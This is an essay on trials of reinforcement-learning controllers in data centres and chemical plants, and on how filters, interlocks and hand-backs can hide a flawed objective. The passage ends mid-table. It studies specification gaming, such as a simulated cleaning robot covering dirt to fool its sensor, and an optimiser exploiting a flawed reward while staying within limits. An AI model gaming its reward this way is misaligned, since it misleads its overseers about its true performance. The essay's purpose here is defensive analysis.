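In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested an AI in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China that hold servers for a large video-sharing website. Every five minutes, the AI set the fan speeds and water valves of the units that blow cold air into the rooms. They report that it ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024, cut cooling energy use by 14–21% and violated no safety or operating limits.

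This AI had far fewer protections than Google's. A server inside the data centre computed the commands and wrote them directly to the cooling units. Zhan and colleagues describe no separate action filter, uncertainty gate or automatic hand-back. The temperature limits, including 25°C for the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, were only penalties in the AI's reward. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties "may not be sufficient to ensure safety under certain special conditions".

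The software did smooth the AI's commands by averaging its latest five outputs. This prevents sudden jumps but, like the rate limit on the reactor's valve, also slows emergency corrections. If the AI raised a fan from 40% to 100%, the fan's command would first rise to only 52% and would take another 20 minutes to reach 100%.

The main protection was that the data centre's operator gave the AI control gradually. At first the AI ran only 4 units in each room, later 6, and finally all 10 or 11. In the early stages the remaining units stayed under their PID controllers, which could respond if the AI let the room get too warm. This protection ended once the AI controlled every unit. The tests of full control that produced the highest savings lasted only 24 hours in one room and 55 hours in the other.

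The savings also need some qualification because the baseline was 14 hours of PID control over two days in May, whereas the tests of full control took place in October and November. The measure, which divides the energy used by the cooling units by the energy used by the servers, also leaves out the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water. The AI tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which could have increased the energy used by that equipment. Zhan and colleagues checked the pump speed and water temperature before and after the AI took over and found no noticeable change. A large unmeasured increase in energy use is therefore unlikely, but measuring the whole system's energy use would have given better evidence.

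Tests on part of a building can also overestimate savings, because conventional units may do work that the AI's units leave undone. According to *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026), such overestimates are common. Zhan and colleagues avoided the most obvious version of this error by counting the energy used by all the cooling units in the room.

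Zhan and colleagues also compared several controllers on a small test system with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C. Two other learned controllers used little energy there but let the air temperature exceed the limit. None of the rival controllers were tried in the production rooms, because they might not have been safe enough. The clean record in production therefore comes from a controller that its developers already had good reason to trust.

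In a longer-running trial, an AI trained in a simulator has set the airflow at one of Meta's data-centre regions since 2021, while separate control loops handle temperature and humidity. Meta reports using 20% less fan energy and 4% less water on average, and says temperatures never went outside the specification. Its description has a similar gap, because it doesn't cover the filters or fallback controllers around the AI. Meta is extending the method to its other existing data centres.

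### Four years on a distillation column

The longest record comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by JSR until 2022 and now by ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional automation had failed to keep the column's liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

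Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the AI took over this task. The AI first trained on a simulator of the column, and engineers reviewed its behaviour. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. On 17 January 2022 the AI took direct control and ran the valves for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Rule-based limits restricted its actions, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and the operators could stop it at any time.

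After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023), the automation company that supplied the AI, reported that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control and that there were no problems, although the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. ENEOS then formally adopted the system. The ENEOS manager quoted in Control Global said that by 2026 the AI had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

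Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's account, which reports a talk at Yokogawa's user conference. The other accounts come from Yokogawa. A chemical plant would be unlikely to keep using a controller for four years if it caused regular trouble, so its long use is good evidence that the arrangement works. The 40% figure is weaker evidence because it compares the AI with earlier manual operation, and no outside group has published the measurements.

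The accounts also differ in ways that affect the safety record. Yokogawa (2022) originally described the 35 days more cautiously, saying that "basically, no human intervention was required". In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times during those weeks to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The operators evidently left it running, but the unbroken run would have ended if they had been told they could stop it.

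An AI controller's actions can be correct even when they surprise operators. *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (Structured Cabling News, 2018) reports that Google's AI once changed the cooling settings during a tornado watch in a way that operators found counterintuitive, but closer examination showed that the change saved energy in those conditions. The ENEOS accounts do not describe the valve movements that worried the operators, so readers can't judge whether the worry was justified.

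It is also unclear how long any one version of the ENEOS controller has run. According to Yokogawa's 2023 release, the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. Either way, the four-year record covers at least two versions, and the 35-day test used the first.

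The fallback at Yokkaichi is unusual because it is manual control by the operators, who did the job before the AI. If the AI stopped after years of use, the interlocks might have to act more often while the operators relearned the job.

Yokogawa has since installed several AI agents that use the same learning algorithm at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. After the agents were trained in a simulator, the companies introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions. Yokogawa (2025) reports reductions of 10–15% in the use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% in electricity use. These were initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still in progress.

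### A trial in which the old controller did better

A trial at the Technical University of Darmstadt had a much less favourable result. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI that ran the heating network of the university's research factory. Every three minutes, the AI decided how to control a gas boiler, two gas-fired units that produce heat and electricity, and a heat store. Existing local controllers continued to operate the pumps and valves.

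One safety layer filtered the AI's available actions so that each heat-and-power unit ran for at least three hours after starting. The other switched control to the old rule-based controller if the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank went outside 45–85°C in production mode, or 40–85°C when the network was only heating the building. The AI resumed automatically once the temperature was back in range, without the operator approval required after the manual switch-offs in Luo and colleagues' trial.

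Each controller in the table ran for 90 days in simulation and three days in the factory. The temperature shortfall measures how far the heat supply fell below its target.

| Measure | Old controller, simulation | AI, simulation | Old controller, factory | AI, factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
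| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of heat-and-power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the AI did better than the old controller on every measure except run length, where longer is better because frequent starts cause wear. In the factory, it did better only on emissions, and its temperature shortfall was three times the old controller's. Three days is a small sample, and the two factory tests began from different conditions. However, the simulator had seemed accurate in a two-day check, when its electricity and gas figures were within about 6% of the measurements.

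The AI also ran the network in a strange way, frequently switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never using the second heat-and-power unit. The operation was stable, as Lademann and colleagues say, but the heat supply was poorer and cost more. A fallback that responds only at 45°C does not correct a supply temperature a few degrees below its 70°C target.

The factory figures may also include periods when the old controller was running. Lademann and colleagues kept measuring during any fallback to it, since the AI would later resume, but they don't report how many fallbacks occurred. If there were many, the column headed "AI" combines results from both controllers.

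### What the reports leave out

None of these reports states how often each layer intervened, which is the most useful number for judging the AI itself.

| Trial | Protections described | Information on interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Uncertainty gate, two checks on actions, fallback, human override | None |
| Luo and colleagues | Uncertainty rule, constraints, building system's checks, hand-back | Some hand-backs mentioned, no count |
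| Zhan and colleagues | Smoothing, PID control of the other units in early tests | None |
| Meta | None in detail | None |
| ENEOS | Rule-based limits, alarms, interlocks, operator's stop | No manual takeovers in 35 days, nothing on the limits |
| Lademann and colleagues | Minimum running time, fallback at temperature limits | No count |

Hand-backs certainly happened at Luo and colleagues' sites, because the team found some sensor problems only after noticing that the plant had "kicked out" the AI. Knowing how often this happened would help readers interpret the 9% and 13% savings, since an AI that was removed twice in three months would be ready for much wider use than one that was removed every afternoon.

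The reports also lack a record of proposed actions alongside executed ones. Luo and colleagues plot some of the water temperatures the AI chose, and Zhan and colleagues show fan speeds and valve positions over two days, but neither shows which proposals an outside layer changed. At the chiller plants, the building management system may have corrected unsafe proposals before they were executed.

ENEOS probably had the best data of this kind, because for six months operators accepted or refused each of the AI's recommendations and entered the accepted ones by hand. If the AI gave advice every 15 minutes, as often as the operators had adjusted the valves, they would have made about 17,500 such decisions. The share they refused, and their reasons, would be better evidence about the controller than the 35 days without a takeover, but the published accounts include neither.

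Most of these omissions occurred simply because the researchers mainly wanted to measure energy savings and the companies had products or achievements to present. But unfavourable results are also less likely to appear in a press release, so the published trials probably overstate how well things go when a plant installs an AI controller.

### A sound controller or a well-contained one

The figures in this hypothetical example are all illustrative. The reactor's owners buy an AI controller without knowing whether it is sound or unsound. In a 35-day trial with 50,400 decisions, a sound controller would make 5 dangerous proposals and an unsound one would make 5,000. The action filter misses one dangerous proposal in 10,000. Each miss leads to a demand on the interlock, which fails once in 200 demands, independently of the filter.

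| | Sound controller | Well-contained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals | 5 | 5,000 |
| Expected demands on the interlock | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a trial without a demand | 99.95% | 61% |
| Chance of a trial without an accident | Over 99.99% | 99.75% |

An accident-free trial reveals less about a controller when the layers around it work better. If the owners consider both kinds of controller equally likely beforehand, a trial without an accident raises the probability that they have the sound one from 50% to only 50.1%. A trial without any demand on the interlock raises it to 62%. The filter's log would show almost immediately which kind they have, because one triggers the filter a thousand times as often as the other.

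If demands on a safety layer arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance of having none in a trial of length T is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A trial without demands therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/T. Longer trials lower this limit slowly, since halving it requires doubling the trial's length.

| Time without a demand | Highest rate still plausible |
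|---|---|
| 35 days | 31 a year |
| 2,000 hours | 13 a year |
| 4 years | 0.75 a year |
| 15 years | 0.2 a year |

The reactor's owners needed a demand rate of at most 0.2 a year to keep the risk of a runaway tolerable. To show this from the trial alone, they would have to run the AI for 15 years without a demand. Even then, the result would apply only if the plant and the controller had stayed the same. The chiller plants' networks were retrained daily and the ENEOS controller changed within months, so neither would meet that condition.

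An owner who intends to keep every layer may reasonably care more about the combined record than about the AI's own quality. Four years of good operation at Yokkaichi are evidence for the whole arrangement, including its limits, interlocks and attentive operators. The difference between the two kinds of controller matters when someone removes part of that arrangement. Google planned to widen its AI's operating range, and Zhan and colleagues' AI went from 4 cooling units to all of them. If engineers replaced the reactor's filter with a looser one that missed one dangerous proposal in 100, the expected number of demands in a 35-day run would be 0.05 with the sound controller and 50 with the other.

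## How much harm can a flawed objective do inside the limits?

A filter can block every dangerous proposal and still allow a costly one, such as the 40% valve opening that wears out the reactor's catalyst. Singha notes that an agent trained with constrained learning can satisfy all its safety constraints and still exploit a flawed reward. The owners can't remove a flaw they haven't found, but they can estimate in advance the most it should cost them in a trial.

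### A bound on the expected loss

While the plant stays within its limits, each day's loss is at most the loss in the worst permitted state. Adding the expected cost of accidents gives, for a trial of T days,

expected loss ≤ ℓT + λTpA

where ℓ is the highest daily loss the limits permit, λ is the number of demands a day, p is the interlock's probability of failure on demand and A is the cost of an accident.

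In a 30-day trial of the reactor, again with illustrative figures, the worst permitted temperature is 95°C, where catalyst wear costs €2,000 a day, or €60,000 in total. With 2 demands a year, a failure probability of 0.005 and a runaway cost of €10 million, the second term is 2 × 30/365 × 0.005 × €10 million ≈ €8,200. The bound is therefore about €68,200, and 88% of it comes from operation in which no safety layer acts.

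If the AI runs at the limit, the owners will almost certainly lose the €60,000, whereas the €8,200 is an average over about 1,200 such trials, one of which would end in a runaway. Since a runaway could also kill people, the owners should cap the frequency of runaways separately, whatever the average cost.

The first term overstates the harm because it includes wear that would have happened anyway. At 80°C, the old controller would have caused about €21,000 of wear in the same month. The AI also makes more product with less coolant. After accounting for both, the owners would be about €20,000 worse off with the AI than with the old controller.

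The second term is a less cautious estimate. The rate of 2 demands a year was for a reactor running at 92°C, and at 95°C a smaller upset can cause a trip. If that doubled the demands, the term would rise to €16,400. The formula also leaves out the cost of shutdowns that work properly, which at €50,000 each would add €8,200 at the original rate.

### Shorter trials, tighter limits and smaller units

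| Trial | Wear | Accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, 95°C limit | €60,000 | €8,200 | €68,200 |
| 10 days instead of 30 | €20,000 | €2,700 | €22,700 |
| 85°C limit | €30,000 | €1,400 | €31,400 |
| Reactor a tenth of the size | €6,000 | €800 | €6,800 |
| Interlock tested just before the trial | €60,000 | €700 | €60,700 |

A shorter trial reduces both terms in proportion and gives the owners an earlier chance to correct the objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows in a theoretical model that an incomplete objective can still produce value if people revise it at regular intervals. Three 10-day trials are therefore better than one 30-day trial, provided someone can measure the catalyst's condition between them.

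Lowering the limit to 85°C halves the wear and reduces the accident term even more. The table assumes that upsets large enough to reach the trip from 85°C happen once every three years. A smaller reactor contains less catalyst and less material that could run away, but it reduces the accident term only if it stands well away from anything expensive. A small vessel also loses heat more easily, so the AI's behaviour there may not carry over to the large one.

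The last row shows the effect of a precaution that takes little effort. Technicians test the interlock the day before the trial and repair any fault. A new hidden fault then has little time to appear, so the average failure probability over the 30 days falls from 0.005 to about 0.0004. This reduces the accident term by more than 90%, but the total by only 11%.

Tighter limits reduce the harm from a flawed objective by restricting what the AI can achieve. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a far more extreme case, in which a very capable agent pursues a fixed, imperfect objective in a complex environment. Under their assumptions, such an agent tends to cause a catastrophe, whereas random or simple behaviour is safe. They also find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. The reactor shows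 a milder version of this effect. A controller that let the temperature vary evenly between 80°C and 95°C would cause about €1,240 of wear a day, compared with €2,000 for an AI that could hold it at exactly 95°C.

### Why an optimiser settles at a limit

The bound uses the worst permitted loss because an optimiser with the wrong objective often causes that much loss. In the reactor, the AI's score rises with every degree. It chose 92°C earlier only because the table listed valve openings in steps of 10 percentage points. With finer steps, it would close the valve to about 34% and stop at 95°C.

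Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for a limit on total expected cost. If every policy with the highest possible reward would exceed the cost budget, then every best policy within the budget uses all of it. If a policy left some of the budget unused, the agent could mix in a small share of one of the over-budget policies and raise the reward while staying within the budget, so the original policy was not the best one.

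Suppose engineers limit the reactor's wear to an average of 30 units an hour. With the earlier figures, a controller that stays at 80°C uses 20 units and scores 88. If it spent 38% of its time at 92°C and the rest at 80°C, it would use the full 30 units and score about 93. Holding 86°C also uses 30 units but scores 95.

The theorem covers average budgets, not a temperature limit that applies at every moment, but the result is the same here because the reactor's score rises steadily with temperature. The AI would stay below a limit if its score peaked there, for instance if the product spoiled above 90°C. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) distinguishes the two cases by each constraint's multiplier, which is roughly the extra reward from loosening the constraint slightly. The multiplier is positive when the constraint restricts the AI and zero when the best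 policy would satisfy it anyway. Near 95°C, another degree would add about 1.2 units an hour to the AI's score, while the owners would lose about 2.6.

Fan and colleagues treat unused room below the limit as a missed opportunity. Their training method deliberately pushes the controller towards the limit whenever it is below it. This is sensible if the reward is right and everything below the limit is acceptable. If the reward is flawed, the method would take the plant to the worst permitted state more reliably.

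Controllers that don't learn also settle at limits. According to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, the most profitable steady state of a chemical plant generally lies where several constraints meet. Engineers move the operating point back from there so that disturbances don't push the plant past a constraint. The distance depends partly on the control system. Under the chiller plants' rule, which adds the spread of the forecasts to their average, an AI whose forecasts have a spread of 2°C could aim for 93°C when the limit is 95°C. If more data reduced the spread to 0.5°C, the AI could move closer to the limit and aim for 94.5°C.

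### When a rare extreme becomes normal operation

Engineers often set a limit based on what the plant can tolerate occasionally. Suppose the reactor reached 95°C for ten hours a year under its old controller. Wear at that temperature costs about €83 an hour, or €830 a year, so nobody had a reason to set the limit lower. An AI that kept the reactor at 95°C all year would cause about €730,000 of wear without exceeding the limit.

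Plants already have a partial answer in integrity operating windows, limits on conditions that damage equipment. The American Petroleum Institute's definition, given in IADC Lexicon's *Integrity Operating Window*, refers to deviations that last for a predetermined time. Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) says that exceeding a "critical" limit typically does damage within hours to days, and exceeding a "standard" one within weeks to months. It warns that staying within the limits makes damage predictable but "does not necessarily mean low rates of damage".

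For an AI, restrictions on duration have to apply inside the limits as well. The reactor's engineers could allow 95°C for ten hours a year and 85°C otherwise. They could also calculate wear from the measured temperature and stop the trial when the total reaches €30,000. By Fan and colleagues' argument, the AI would probably use the whole allowance, but the first term of the bound then could not exceed €30,000, however the AI varied the temperature.

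### What the bound assumes

The calculation is valid only if the limits cover every variable that matters, the sensors are accurate, damage does not accumulate undetected, and the effects stop when the trial does. These assumptions matter more for an AI that runs at a limit than for a controller that stays well inside it.

### A 47°F setpoint under a 45°F limit

Luo and colleagues describe how their AI handled two sensors that gave different readings. The water supplied to the building had to measure no warmer than 45°F (about 7°C) at a master sensor, but each chiller used its own sensor to hold its setpoint. In one case the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor, so a setpoint of 45°F produced water that the master sensor measured at 43°F.

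At times the AI controlled the chiller to make the supply water as warm as the 45°F limit allowed. It learned from the data that setting the chiller to 47°F would make the master sensor read 45°F. This was legitimate because the limit applied to the master sensor, and Luo and colleagues treated the chiller's sensor as the miscalibrated one. A person who saw only the 47°F setpoint and the 45°F limit might have wrongly reported a violation.

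If the master sensor had been the inaccurate one, reading 2°F low, the same behaviour would have supplied water at a true 47°F and broken the limit. The AI would have received identical data in both cases, as would any filter that relied on the master sensor. A more accurate forecast would not have helped, because the forecast predicted the sensor's reading rather than the water's true temperature.

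A sensor error does little harm when a controller stays far from the limit, but it can do much more when the controller runs close to it. Suppose the reactor's thermometer reads 3°C low. The old controller, aiming for 80°C, would run the reactor at 83°C. An AI aiming for 95°C would run it at 98°C, where wear alone costs about €2,460 a day. Over 30 days that comes to about €74,000, which exceeds the whole bound of €68,200. The margin before a trip would also shrink from 5°C to 2°C.

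Engineers can find such errors by comparing sensors that should agree. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should be nearly the same temperature as the water in the common supply pipe. Luo and colleagues plotted one reading against the other and found that the sensors had drifted apart, and that the readings jumped when someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors. For the reactor, the interlock's separate thermometer would allow the same check before and during the trial.

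### Variables without a limit

A temperature limit restricts catalyst wear only because wear depends on temperature. If rapid temperature swings also crack the catalyst, an AI could cause cracks by alternating quickly between 85°C and 94°C without breaking the limit. The €60,000 would not include the cost of those cracks.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the things the owner values compete for limited resources, and the AI's objective includes only some of them. If the AI's optimisation settles at a final state, everything omitted from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If anything omitted were still above its minimum, the AI could give up a little of it to gain more of something in its objective.

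They add that this outcome need not be bad for the owner, since the lowest possible value may be quite tolerable. Operating limits can help keep it tolerable. In the reactor, the 95°C limit caps how fast the AI can wear out the catalyst. If nobody has thought to limit a variable, only the physics of the plant sets its minimum. The model applies less well to variables that don't compete with the objective. If running cooler used less coolant and also preserved the catalyst, the AI would protect the catalyst by accident.

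Compressor wear in heat pumps is a real case of a variable omitted from the objective. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) tested an AI controller in an occupied house in Madrid. Its reward covered comfort and energy but not the wear caused by starting the compressor too often. They limited it to two actions an hour, partly to protect the compressor, after allowing up to 12 in simulation brought no substantial improvement. The limit sacrificed little performance because a heated floor responds slowly. It protects the compressor without a wear penalty in the reward, but setting it for that purpose required knowing that frequent starts cause damage.

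Adding the missing term to the reward is a more direct remedy, but its effect can depend on the learning algorithm. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) added a penalty for compressor wear to a heat-pump controller's reward and trained two well-known algorithms with it. One learned to vary the heat pump's output smoothly and stopped switching it on and off. The other switched between extremes and caused more starts than the baseline controller, despite the penalty.

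A variable can also get worse even when the reward includes it. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built a controller for a hotel's chilled-water valves. The controller has so far only logged its advice. Its reward includes comfort and energy use, but they chose not to reward energy use below the target, because a closed valve could then earn reward while the guests' comfort collapsed. A limit on valve position would not prevent this, since closed is a normal position for a valve.

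Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable but struggled to list all the constraints in advance, which they had never had to do for the old controller. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) likewise cautions against assuming that designers can specify every relevant constraint, and warns that with a wrong objective, safe learning methods "can converge to arbitrarily undesirable policies". "Arbitrarily" is too strong for a single cooling valve, because its effects are limited. It is more apt for an AI that controls dozens of settings, some of which affect equipment that nobody is monitoring.

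### Damage that outlasts the trial

The bound attributes each day's loss to the plant's state on that day, so it fails for damage that causes no loss until it reaches a threshold. Suppose a crack in the reactor wall grows by 0.1 mm a day at 95°C and 0.01 mm a day at 80°C, and the wall fails when the crack reaches 5 mm. After a 30-day trial at 95°C, the crack is 3 mm deep and the owners have lost only catalyst. The old controller then takes over at 80°C, and the wall fails 200 days later. The wall has lasted 230 days from the start of the trial, compared with 500 if the plant had stayed at 80°C. The temperature never reached 100°C, so the interlock never had to act.

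Damage can build up inside limits that an industry considers safe, as it did before the 2010 explosion at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington. The accident killed seven workers and did not involve AI. Hot hydrogen had slowly cracked a forty-year-old steel heat exchanger until it ruptured, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016). Refineries used published curves to separate safe from unsafe combinations of temperature and hydrogen pressure, and CSB found that the damage had occurred on the safe side. The 2016 edition of the standard containing these curves reported 13 more failures below the old curve for carbon steel. CSB also criticised the replacement curve because it still permitted conditions that had severely damaged the Tesoro exchanger.

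Inspection could not be relied on to find the cracks, which were microscopic and localised. CSB found that few inspectors had the expertise to identify them. CSB's *Preventive Maintenance* adds that the inspection strategy was based on the exchanger's design conditions rather than its actual operating conditions. An AI can create the same mismatch at any plant if it moves the process to a new operating point while the inspection schedule is still based on the old one.

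The CSB preferred replacing the steel with a more resistant one, which would protect the equipment without relying on a limit or an inspector. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, also advises keeping vulnerable steel more than 28°C below the new curve. This margin allows for a misplaced limit, but an optimiser would use it up unless the engineers entered the lower temperature as the limit.

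Other effects can also continue after the AI is switched off. Luo and colleagues discarded two hours of data after each change of controller. That may be long enough for the effects on chilled water to pass, but a worn catalyst does not recover by itself. IChemE warns that gradual changes such as loss of catalyst activity can lead a plant to breach its operating limits by accident. In the reactor, this could happen if operators raised the temperature after the trial to recover the lost output. The owners should inspect the catalyst and the vessel before and after the trial, and keep counting losses until both are back to normal or replaced.

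### Adding a constraint to a flawed reward

Once designers know how an AI exploits its reward, they can add a constraint against it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this with a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot could vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. The true goal was to deliver dirt to the bin, but the reward came from a sensor that counted squares that did not look dirty, so covering dirt earned as much as removing it.

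Trained on the sensor's reward, the robot covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty for each piece covered and for any piece the robot was still carrying at the end.

| Final run | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor's score | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |
| Pieces delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |

The constraint stopped the covering but did not fix the sensor, which gave both robots the same score even though the second robot still left half the job undone. Osei attributes the unfinished work to poor navigation and describes the final policy as free of both exploits. However, the robot covered nothing in that run and still had a penalty count of 1, so it must have ended the run carrying a piece it never delivered.

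The two deliveries also weren't due to the penalty alone. The second robot trained for longer, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised robot. The penalty discouraged cheating, but the robot apparently also needed examples of the right behaviour. All the training used a single layout.

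The study's most useful result is that, over a run, the increase in the sensor's score exactly equals the pieces delivered plus the penalty count. If a hard limit kept the penalty count at or below K, the robot's apparent performance could exceed its true performance by at most K. Osei proved this but did not train a robot under such a limit.

An equation of the same form applies to the reactor, where the AI's score equals the plant's worth to its owners plus the cost of catalyst wear. A €30,000 cap on accumulated wear would therefore limit the gap between score and worth to €30,000. Both equations depend on someone having identified everything that contributes to the gap. If running hot also shortened the life of the reactor's seals, the AI could stay under the cap on catalyst wear while the owners lost more than €30,000.

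## How can a safety layer hide a flawed objective?

People usually discover an error because it causes trouble, and a good safety layer prevents much of that trouble. For example, the Therac-20 and Therac-25 radiation therapy machines contained the same software error, but only the Therac-20 had hardware that kept the error from hurting patients.

### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

Both machines could treat patients with X-rays or with a beam of electrons. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a treatment in March 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. One part of the Therac-25's program missed the correction and kept its earlier settings, while another part positioned the equipment for electrons. The screen still showed that the beam was ready. The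 patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. In April the same error gave a second patient an overdose, and he died within three weeks.

A radiation therapy school in Chicago used a Therac-20 for teaching. Ever since the school acquired it, the machine had blown fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week, and then run for months without trouble. After the Tyler accidents, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, heard about the software error and looked for it on the school's machine. About two months later, he found that the same error blew the fuses when users edited the treatment settings in certain ways. New students triggered it because they made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways.

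The Therac-20 had separate circuits that monitored the electron beam and kept it from switching on in this condition, whereas the Therac-25 relied largely on software. The circuits protected Therac-20 patients from this error. But they also reduced a potentially fatal error to an occasional nuisance, so nobody had a pressing reason to find its cause.

The manufacturer, AECL, had reused routines from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that reused software is safe because people have already used it extensively. Its safety depends on the system around it, and the Therac-20's good record came from the software and the circuits together.

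### From a coding error to a flawed objective

The Therac error was a coding error that made the program do something its designers had not intended, and a programmer who knew where to look could correct it. An AI with a flawed objective, by contrast, does exactly what its designers asked. The flaw also affects every decision the AI makes, whereas the Therac error appeared only when someone edited the settings in a particular way.

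The reactor's filter corrects a dangerous valve position regardless of why the AI proposed it, just as the circuits kept the beam off regardless of why the settings were wrong. Both protections prevent the accident that would have exposed the error. Leveson and Turner also note that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors. Most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements, such as omissions, and leaving catalyst wear out of the objective is an omission of this kind.

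The filter never acts on the losses at 92°C, which go unnoticed only because nobody measures the catalyst. But it does hide how far the AI would go if nothing stopped it. It can do this through the trial's results, what the AI learns, and the trust people place in the layer.

### Results that depend on the executed actions

The earlier 35-day example showed that good layers can make an unsound controller look sound, because a trial's results depend on the executed actions. Good layers can also make a badly flawed objective look only slightly flawed. Suppose the reactor's owners test two AIs that leave the 95°C limit entirely to the filter. One has the usual objective and would settle at 97°C without a filter. The other has the same objective, except that a misplaced decimal point makes coolant ten times as expensive, so this AI would shut the valve completely without a filter.

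With the filter, the reactor stays near 95°C in both cases, and output, coolant use and catalyst wear are almost the same. The results therefore don't show whether, without the filter, the AI would wear out the catalyst a little faster or depend on the interlock to prevent a runaway.

Hand-back distorts results in another way, because it removes the AI from the hours in which it does worst. Suppose an AI runs a building's chillers and uses 12% less energy than the old controller in 90% of hours. In the remaining 10%, on the hottest afternoons, it would use 20% more. In those hours it also breaks a temperature limit, so the plant hands control back to the old controller. If every hour normally used the same amount of energy, the AI's saving without any hand-backs would be

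0.9 × 12% − 0.1 × 20% = 8.8%

The reported saving would be 12% if only the hours under AI control were counted, but 10.8% over the whole trial, because the old controller saves nothing while it runs the plant. An owner who plans to keep the same hand-back rule should use the 10.8%. The 8.8% is a better measure of the AI itself, but the trial can't provide it because the AI never ran the plant on those afternoons.

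| Share of hours handed back | Saving in the AI's hours | Saving over the whole trial | Saving if the AI had run throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 12% | 9.6% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 12% | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 12% | 7.2% | −0.8% |

In the last row, the AI would waste energy overall, yet a report covering only the hours it controlled would still show a 12% saving. The distortion is larger if the difficult hours also use more energy. If the hot afternoons normally used twice as much energy as other hours, the 8.8% in the first row would fall to 6.2%.

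A safety layer can hide a flawed objective when the harm the AI causes appears in the fallback controller's record. If the AI's objective counts only the next few minutes of energy use, the AI might save energy in the morning by letting the building warm up. At noon the building gets too hot, and the old controller takes over to cool it. The trial then counts the morning's saving as the AI's and the afternoon's extra consumption as the old controller's. Similarly, if the reactor's AI handed back control after several months at 92°C, the PID loop would take over a reactor with a worn catalyst, and the drop in output would appear in the loop's record.

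### No signal from a blocked action

A filter can prevent an AI that learns while it runs the plant from finding out which of its proposals are bad. At 95°C, the shield described earlier allows valve openings of 60% or more. If the AI proposes 0%, 20% or 50%, the shield opens the valve to 60%. The resulting temperature and score are the same in all three cases, so the AI gets no indication that 0% is a worse proposal than 50%.

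What the AI learns also depends on which action the software stores. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that some algorithms can learn only from actions chosen by the current controller. For these, the software has to store the proposed action together with the result of the executed one. The reactor's records would then show a shut valve at 95°C followed by a safe fall in temperature. Other algorithms can learn from the executed action. Their records would be accurate but would contain nothing about what a shut valve does.

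The two gaps matter only if the filter fails, or if engineers loosen or remove it because the trial went well.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in a computer game. Two snakes compete to eat all the apples of their own colour, and a snake can also lose by crashing. At each crossing, a shield calculated the risk of a collision over the next several moves and blocked turns that were too risky. Könighofer and colleagues trained one agent without a shield and three with one. Two of the shielded agents lost 100 points for each blocked turn, the same penalty as for losing a game. All four agents then played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 games without a shield.

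| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
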